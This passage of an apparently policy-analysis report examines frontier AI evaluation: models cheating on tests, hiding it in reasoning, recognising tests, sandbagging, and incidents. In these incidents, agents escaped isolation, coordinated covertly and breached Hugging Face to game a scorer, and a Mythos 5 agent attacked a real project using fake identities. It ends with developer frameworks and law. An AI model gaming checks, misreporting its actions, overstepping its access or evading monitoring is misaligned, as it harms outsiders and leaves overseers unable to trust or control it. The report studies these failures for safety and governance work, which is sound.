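A likely explanation for this pattern is that training against cheating and unauthorised actions worked in many situations but failed in one that AISI had just devised. OpenAI's interest in good results for its own product isn't enough to explain it, because OpenAI built at least two of these tests after Astra's training had finished, and Apollo's result points the same way. Testers therefore need results from many situations, including new ones, and can't sum up a model's propensities in one number. AISI says that searching for failures not seen in earlier models is an urgent and unsolved problem.

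### Cheating and what it does to a score

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes models' attempts to cheat across the institute's cyber capability evaluations. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. Without being prompted to cheat, the models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the testing software for answers.

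All five models in the analysis cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are lower bounds, because the language model AISI used to search the records may have missed cases. Cheating didn't rise or fall clearly with capability, and AISI thinks the details of each model's training matter more.

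When asked afterwards, the models didn't always admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was little more reliable than their answers. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cheating cases, and Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40%. AISI has staff read the records before it publishes capability results, and says that as far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated those results.

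Testers who find cheating have to decide how to score it. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task that would take a person a day. It solves the task honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the testers discard the cheating attempts. Depending on the scoring, the model's 50% time horizon could therefore be below a day, above a day or about a day.

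METR (2026) had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any public model it had tested with the same software:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

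Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the first figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. The last figure would put Sol at nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure can underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the resulting interval extended up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

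METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR relied partly on evidence from the developer for a test that was meant to be independent.

A tester who finds that a model has cheated should publish two scores, one counting cheating as failure and one counting it as success, then close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. Cyber tests are harder to score, because a model that breaks into the testing software has failed the task but has also shown that it can hack.

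### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters because the model may behave better than it would in normal use, or take less care because it thinks nothing is at stake. Most of the evidence comes from models' written reasoning. Apollo found that, at a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. Apollo therefore doesn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests, including the 0.17% above, as substantial evidence that Astra is well or badly aligned.

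These figures can miss cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it in its written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information, so such cases may be getting harder to detect. Agents can also infer a lot about where they are running. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in an isolated environment had inferred who was operating it and identified the institute by name.

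One response is to make tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past use of its software, replayed them up to the last step, and had each model continue from there. Another model then compared pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Astra still showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original records.

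OpenAI then left out every case in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so openly stated awareness of testing doesn't explain its better result in that comparison. Astra could still have done better because it recognised tests without saying so.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch something worse. If a future model showed far less misconduct, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders can't settle that question with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

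### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it hid a dangerous skill this way, its developer might release it without the right protections. AISI has confirmed that even open-weight models several generations behind the frontier can sandbag when told to. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect sandbagging.

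Evidence that models deliberately underperform on tests unprompted is lacking. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for reasoning about underperforming and found none, although in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. If the runs were independent and the search missed nothing, zero cases in 2,700 would put the true rate of such reasoning below about 0.11% with 95% confidence. This limit does not cover models that underperform without saying so in their reasoning. The result dates from December 2025, before Astra and Mythos.

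Evaluators mainly look for sandbagging by having another program read the model's output and reasoning, or by using probes to check the model's internal activity for signs of deception. In AISI's experiments, probes worked well on small models, but both methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. Part of the difficulty is that a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one, and models make more honest mistakes on hard tasks.

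### Whether propensity needs its own track

The case for putting propensity under autonomy is that a model is dangerous by itself only if it is both able and inclined to act against people's wishes, so someone has to consider the two together. One long agent run can provide evidence on both. METR concentrated on capability when it tested Sol because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. A small institute might reasonably do the same and record any misconduct it sees during the tests.

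But the two kinds of test need different conditions. Autonomy tests need thorough elicitation, which would spoil a propensity test, because a propensity test measures what the model does without encouragement. AISI also found no clear link between capability and cheating, and Astra misbehaved less than the weaker Sol on most of the tests in the table above. If an institute combined the two results in one autonomy score, a rise could mean that the model had become more skilled or less obedient, and these call for different responses.

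Unauthorised behaviour can also occur outside autonomy tests. AISI found cheating in its cyber work, and a model could deliberately underperform on a biology test. If an autonomy team were solely responsible for tracking such behaviour, it might never see the cyber or biology records.

The best objection to a separate track for propensity is that its measurements aren't stable enough yet. AISI's tests of Astra gave rates of 0.4%, 12% and 29.2% in related scenarios, so the outcome of a rule that stopped a release at, say, 5% would depend mostly on how testers wrote the instructions. That is a good argument against a single numerical threshold, but it doesn't justify merging propensity into the autonomy track, where the unstable numbers would be harder to see.

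Propensity for unauthorised behaviour should therefore have its own track, which puts every model through the same set of situations, plus some new ones each time. A serious violation of an explicit prohibition would be a better trigger for action than the average rate of violations. The institute should consider these results together with the autonomy results when it judges the risk of losing control of a model. Every track should also check for evaluation awareness and sandbagging, since either could make a cyber or biology result wrong.

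## Incidents and observation of systems in use

In July 2026, AI models attacked real companies and people during hacking tests. Incidents like these are a separate kind of evidence because nobody chose the scenario or decided in advance what to measure. They can reveal behaviour that no test was designed to find, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The breach of its systems began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model, with the usual protections against hacking switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model was responsible for most of what followed. It was about the size of Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and work with other agents.

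Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They took login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of first running code on one worker, they had administrative access to several groups of servers.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. According to the investigators' figures in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in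 the attack.

The agents were apparently trying to get a better score. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. According to the investigators' later account, agents found a way to cheat that worked across ExploitGym within four hours, but they still needed the scoring software to accept it. They spent days on that problem, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

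Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own systems on 20 July, after an alert about those systems led it to stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. The table lists the main events from OpenAI's report. The server supplied software packages to agents that were not supposed to have open internet access.

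| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left each other notes on the server, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym but let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Used the server so heavily that it became unavailable | Took it offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
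| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Noticed nothing suspicious until 19 July |

The May events happened during training, when agents got tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. A test shortly before release would have come too late to prevent them. The research model might never have had such a test, since OpenAI didn't intend to release it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

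### Skills that tests measure one agent at a time

Results from the evaluation tracks had predicted much of this. Cyber tests had shown that models could find and exploit flaws, and in March UK AISI had introduced a benchmark that tests whether models can break out of isolated environments. On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, UK AISI published its findings on cheating, including attacks on systems other than the target.

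The published tests were much less informative about cooperation, because they usually give each agent its own task and score it alone. Suppose an attack has four steps and an agent has a 10% chance at each. Working alone, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing all four. Twenty agents that don't communicate have about a 0.2% chance that at least one will finish. But if each step needs only one success, which the agents then share, the chance is:

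(1 − 0.9²⁰)⁴ ≈ 0.60

The example generously assumes that attempts at each step are independent, but it shows why sharing matters. OpenAI's agents shared credentials and working methods in this way. A low score on a chain of difficult steps therefore provides little reassurance about a large group of agents.

Shared results also make a test's statistics less reliable. The usual error bars assume that one run doesn't affect another, so once agents pass each other solutions, 1,200 runs may contain far less information than 1,200 independent runs would. Reading the transcripts also helps less than it used to, because 7% of those the investigators examined were spoofed.

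### UK AISI's own incident

Between 25 and 28 July, UK AISI compared two simulated networks in 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they didn't have to break out of anything.

In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 mistook a stranger's open-source project for part of the test. It tried to get malicious code accepted into the project and created fake identities to vouch for the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. Demir had begun to doubt his judgement when the fake accounts argued with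 him. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The unauthorised activity had been going on since 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, because the evaluation itself was not being monitored as it ran.

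AISI already had evidence that models would attack the wrong systems, but it had not expected them to deceive real people. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. In *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, Obsolete asks why the institute was running such a test without better controls four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The criticism is fair. Obsolete also praises AISI for publishing a thorough report within a week.

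The test was part of the cause. The task was hard, a faulty prompt in some runs led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the right instructions, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the misbehavior.

In October, AISI published experiments on the causes. It gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model attacked just as often when the summary made clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out. Whenever its justifications were wrong about whether a target was real, they treated a real target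 as simulated.

AISI calls this motivated reasoning. The one-sided errors are good evidence for that, because a model that was simply confused should sometimes mistake a simulated target for a real one. The result also weakens a reassuring reading of GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, that a model attacks only because it thinks nothing is real, since evidence that a target was real made no difference, at least for Mythos 5.

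Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The replays began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% isn't the chance that Mythos 5 would attack someone during an ordinary hacking task. The gap between the models is more informative, because it suggests that the situation alone did not cause the attack.

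### Breaches at other developers

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in evaluations built by one outside partner. It says Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. In the first three incidents, reported on 30 July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These cases are weaker evidence of bad intent than AISI's cases, because the models had been misinformed. Obsolete identifies the partner in the first three as the security company Irregular. It also says that OpenAI's models hacked a real target after Irregular made the same mistake with them.

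An incident with Meta's Muse Spark also exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls, according to Kumari. The Indian Express lists Google and China's Moonshot AI among the companies that have disclosed undesired behaviour by agents, but gives no details.

### Changes to dangerous tests

After its incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced that it had completed the first phase of its security work, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes:

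- The institute has tightened its controls on internet access. Its August report had promised that staff would have to justify such access each time, instead of granting it by default.
- It monitors evaluations as they run. The monitoring is meant to flag or block actions outside the task, not just record them.
- It has reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. In August it had said that designers should assume a capable model may exceed its task, limit the possible damage in advance, and check that the intended solution works.

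OpenAI shut down the research model, blocked ExploitGym, and is strengthening its isolation and monitoring. It also promised to review testing by outsiders, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test, according to CyberScoop.

Clear rules for stopping an evaluation may matter most. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to the right evaluation but decided they didn't need to stop it. Testers should agree before a run which actions will end it, and give someone on duty the authority to end it.

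### The value and risk of realism

Tests that are too restricted can miss dangerous abilities, because real attackers have the internet and don't obey the rules of an exercise. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is more realistic: it simulates a company's well-protected network and has no planted route for the attacker. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The two newer models did original security research during the runs, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

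Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Despite that preparation, a network fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network also had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the models could get past a capable security team.

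The value of this test came from its realistic network, which testers can build without involving strangers. Live internet access is harder to justify. AISI had allowed it so that agents could download tools, but testers could install most tools beforehand. A limited connection doesn't fully solve the problem, since OpenAI's agents escaped through the server meant to replace direct access. Cutting the connection may lower some scores, because an agent might need a tool that nobody foresaw. That loss is acceptable when the alternative risks harming people who never agreed to take part, and testers can report the score as a lower bound.

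Simulating the whole internet avoids this risk, but models may recognise the simulation and behave differently. Institutes therefore still need evidence from ordinary use.

### Watching agents in use

Developers can monitor a model in use for months, whereas a pre-release test may last only days. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that pre-release tests are necessary but that control should depend more on gradual deployment and live monitoring.

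UK AISI has studied use on a larger scale by analysing 177,000 tools for AI agents, which are software that lets agents do things such as search a database or send an email. AISI presents the study as a way to monitor which tasks agents perform. Such data can help an institute choose realistic test tasks, and a rise in tools for sensitive work would be an early sign of greater exposure. But an inventory of tools can't show how often agents misuse them.

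Reports of misuse are closer to actual harm. Developers publish some of the cases they catch on their own services, and victims report others. The Jakarta Post says that separate AI-assisted cyberattacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Such attacks are consistent with the prediction from the cyber track that models can help attackers, but they don't measure uplift, since the attackers might have managed without AI. The reports leave out misuse that nobody detects and most misuse of open-weight models on private computers, where the models' developers can't see it.

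Agents can also cause problems without a malicious user. Narayan, the British AI minister, has described an OpenAI agent that accessed information on an Australian government website without authorisation. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the British government will develop procedures to contain incidents involving agents and support the people affected.

### Selective disclosure and missing denominators

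Companies largely decide which incidents outsiders can examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only 7–13 July, so the inquiry's main period excluded the warnings in May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators did say that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones. It has documented dozens more incidents across all major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

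Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many runs could have led to the same kind of incident. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found no further incidents as severe as its four. Dividing four by 9.2 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because a web address in a transcript doesn't prove that the model had a working connection, and many of those runs may not have involved a hard hacking task.

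UK AISI did publish the total number of runs. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The 95% Wilson interval for Mythos 5 is about 11% to 35%, but the true uncertainty is larger because the interval assumes independent runs. Some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, and some had the faulty prompt. The rate applies only to those two simulated networks, with internet access and no cyber classifiers.

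Developers and institutes could make future incident reports far more informative by publishing in each one how many runs had the same access, how many of those runs they searched, and how many showed the same behaviour.

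## What the written rules let each track do to a release

Written rules set out in advance who must act on a test result or an incident, and what they must do. The heaviest consequences tied to a particular track come from a developer's own policy. OpenAI's policy calls for a halt to development at its highest level of risk in cyber, in chemistry and biology, and in AI research. The main federal rule in the United States covers only cyber and attaches no consequence to a bad result. European law lets a regulator take a model off the market, but doesn't tie that power to any particular test.

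### The weights by track

The table uses the four steps introduced earlier (informs, requires safeguards, restricts access, stops). It covers OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main policy on severe risks; OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian law; and President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. A dash means the document sets no condition for that track.

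| Track | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | High: requires safeguards "for external deployment". Critical: stops ("halt further development") | Three tiers; stops if the remaining risk is too high | Informs, through a "classified benchmarking process" |
| Chemical and biological | High: requires safeguards "before external deployment". Critical: stops ("halt further development") | Three tiers; stops if the remaining risk is too high | – |
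| Autonomy | AI self-improvement only. High: security controls, with no condition on release. Critical: stops ("halt further development") | Three tiers for "loss of control", mostly "exploratory"; stops if the remaining risk is too high | – |
| Safeguards | Stops a High model until protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Stops a model "unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" | – |
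| Propensity | Requires stronger safeguards, but only if the model is High or Critical in another track | Included in "loss of control" | – |
| Human influence | – | Informs; the approach "remains exploratory" | – |

None of these rules specifically requires restricted access. OpenAI counts vetting users as a safeguard, so it can meet a High condition either by making the model harder to misuse or by limiting who can use it.

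### From a score to a decision

In OpenAI's framework, a model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. "Severe harm" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

A model is High in cyber if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. It is Critical if it can build working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

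A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The control groups in the human trials described earlier had the internet of 2025 instead. Fixing the baseline at 2021 stops the threshold from rising as AI becomes ordinary, because a model that only matches its rivals still counts as helping. But it is hard to give a control group the internet of 2021, so OpenAI has to estimate the difference. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which describes many participants in the eight-week laboratory trial better than it describes the people without scientific training whom UK AISI recruited.

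OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and sets a warning score for each test in advance. An internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study. The group can skip the deep dive if the scores stay below the warning levels, so the automated tests largely determine whether anyone runs these slower and more realistic studies.

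This puts a lot of weight on low scores. According to OpenAI, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has. To avoid missing an ability, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best tools available. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, which is a good reason to order a deep dive whenever a score comes close to the warning level.

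Once a model is rated High, its release depends on the safeguards track. OpenAI must identify how the harm could happen, choose protections, and decide how to measure each one's effectiveness and how effective it must be. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, more testing or different conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

The framework gives no general figure for how effective protections must be, such as how many hours an expert should need to find a jailbreak. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the current version, argues that the framework is not much of a commitment, partly because of how it treats the level of assurance. But a strict standard would be hard to write. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a rule that allowed none would have blocked them all. OpenAI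 could still publish the figure it used for each release, so that outsiders could judge whether its standard was weakening.

### How firm the halt is

At the Critical level, the rule applies to development as well as release. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework OpenAI published in April 2025 didn't contain that standard. The company had no Critical models then and expected to update the framework before it had one.

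OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the company's requirements for cyber safeguards. They must robustly prevent malicious users from building exploits for unknown flaws in critical systems or attacking well-protected targets from start to finish. They must also rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own, both during development and after release. OpenAI itself judged GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficient.

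Under the written rules, a Critical result therefore puts a strong constraint on a release but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI itself rates the model, writes the standard and decides whether the safeguards meet it. The rule still has some force, because OpenAI has to find the safeguards sufficient before it can go ahead, and anyone can later compare that judgement with what happens. OpenAI was still using the rating in November 2026, when it gave a Critical model to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

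OpenAI can also weaken the protections it requires in a field if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that field without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

This clause is reasonable in that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. But the situation it describes is realistic, since open-weight models have been only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber. Anyone can remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, so it is very easy for OpenAI to be "more protective" than that model's developer. The main limit on OpenAI's use of the clause is the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

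OpenAI has since promised to revise the framework to cover training and deployment together, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It also described new monitoring for training runs and tests in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff at once. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

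Under this rule, evidence of propensity can directly stop a run, but not a release. The rule would have been useful before the Hugging Face breach, when staff traced an alert to the right evaluation but let the evaluation continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the runs it covers. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the protections by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against both misuse and misalignment after release.

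### Why autonomy and propensity carry less weight

The *Preparedness Framework* covers only part of the autonomy track. Its tracked category there is AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security, but reaching High adds no condition for release.

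The Critical level has two alternative conditions. One is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The other is progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months, so that an advance like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks. The speed condition can't give early warning, because if OpenAI took three months to confirm that the speed-up had lasted, it would build about three new generations in that time. The agent condition could give a warning sooner, but Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the field has no agreed way to measure AI that improves itself.

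OpenAI's framework lists self-replication and long unsupervised operation only as "research categories", because OpenAI considers them too poorly understood to track fully. If a model can carry out a long harmful operation without direction and is also High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI may require a report on protections against misalignment. A high RepliBench score by itself would therefore have almost no effect under the written rules. For sandbagging, OpenAI plans either to find a test method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability. Either approach could affect a release by raising the level assigned to the model in cyber or biology.

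*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that cyber is the only tracked category in which a High rating triggers protections against the model itself. OpenAI's reason is that a model skilled at hacking could get past the isolation and monitoring that control all the other risks. The Hugging Face breach supports that reasoning. But a model that does much of a company's research also has many chances to plant flaws in the code used to oversee it, even without exceptional hacking skill, so a High rating in self-improvement should trigger the same protections.

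Propensity results can also count in favour of a release. OpenAI can argue that a model is safe by showing that it has given very few signs of deception or scheming. That argument is weaker when the model recognises that it is being tested, as Astra often did.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for loss of control, defined by how capable a model is and how well it can evade monitoring. The tiers measure a model's abilities and barely reflect its inclinations. A model that often attacked outsiders, but clumsily, could be in the lowest tier, while a model that could evade every monitor but never tried to would be in a higher one. The tiers are useful for deciding how much monitoring a model needs, but they don't replace a condition based on what the model does.

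### Anthropic's lighter instruments

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as a voluntary framework, took effect on 8 July. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a plan for the company's own safety work called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Risk Reports with provisions for outside review. A published report gives readers information, but any further effect depends on what the company decides to do about the findings. Outside review gives Anthropic's reports a check that is optional under OpenAI's framework, which allows its advisory group to seek independent opinions.

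Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and one for AI research. Anthropic (2026) clarified the AI research threshold in April, in version 3.1, after readers questioned its language about AI doubling the rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical condition requires a fivefold speed-up, so on speed alone Anthropic's threshold is lower. The two companies could therefore measure the same acceleration and report it differently, which makes their announcements about self-improvement hard to compare.

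### What European and state law add

OpenAI groups the risks it assesses under the EU's code of practice and California's law into four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The last category matters because OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, saying it didn't meet the definition of severe harm. The company still has no settled way to test for manipulation before release and thinks monitoring afterwards may work better. That is plausible for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model, but it means worrying results from a persuasion study are unlikely to delay a release.

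The legal document also defines serious harm at a much lower level than the company's own policy, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet its upper two tiers in cyber and biology repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. A disaster on this smaller scale could take less skill than a Critical model has, and perhaps less than a High one has. A developer that took the lower definition seriously might therefore need a lower threshold too.

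The EU's AI Act goes further than any of these documents in one respect. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. It also lets the European Commission ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine developers that don't comply. The Act could therefore lead to the "restricts access" or "stops" steps in any of the four categories, but the table has no column for it because the Commission would have to decide case by case.

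California's law, SB 53, works mainly by disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests, require an outside audit or let the state block a release. But because developers must follow their published frameworks, promises that would otherwise be voluntary become legally binding. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI has named as its framework under this law, bars the release of a model whose remaining risk is too high. OpenAI decides what is too high, so the state would struggle to prove a breach unless the company ignored its own conclusion.

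New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also place duties on frontier developers. OpenAI argues that the three state laws share requirements and form a consensus that Congress could adopt. Khan, who works at a California research group called the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that state laws, the European code and existing voluntary commitments don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so combining them would take a lot of drafting.

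OpenAI also wants a federal law to require annual outside audits. Khan notes that the auditor would check only whether a company followed its own framework, and that the company would choose and pay the auditor. She thinks government staff might do the work faster and more independently, since there are roughly five frontier developers to cover. According to Transformer, a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act would instead have the American testing centre license the auditors, but developers wouldn't have to follow their recommendations.

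### The executive order of June 2026

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* calls for a "voluntary framework" rather than compulsory federal review. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for that decision while a model is in development, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to choose trusted partners who will get it early.

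Under the executive order, government access lasts up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", who may well receive it before the public. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) instead puts government access 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, a month earlier than JURIST's version implies. Because 30 days is a maximum, the developer could also offer a week.

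Before the order, some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the American agency that approves medicines. Under the final order, nobody can read the relevant section as authority for a compulsory licence or clearance. This is narrower than the explicit ban on the FDA approach that Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reports. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department has such powers, which the order neither created nor removed, and used export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026.

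Companies may still feel obliged to take part. Ropes & Gray calls the framework voluntary but with mandatory implications, and TechTarget notes that businesses with government contracts may unofficially have to join. A developer that refused might lose sales to federal agencies. That pressure could be strong, but it depends on officials and customers, not on a model's score.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the testing framework was ready in August, a White House official said talks on the next steps were under way. As written, the order puts the cyber track at the "informs" step. The label "covered frontier model" leads to offers of access and cooperation, but the order contains no instruction for handling a model found to be exceptionally dangerous. It also omits biology and autonomy.

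### A mandatory evaluation that can't block a release

OpenAI proposed a compulsory alternative in June 2026. Under its blueprint for a federal law, which Khan reproduces and criticises, CAISI would have to test the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and equipment. It would assess their abilities, safeguards and remaining risk. It could recommend changes but couldn't approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. The law would set a deadline for the tests, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

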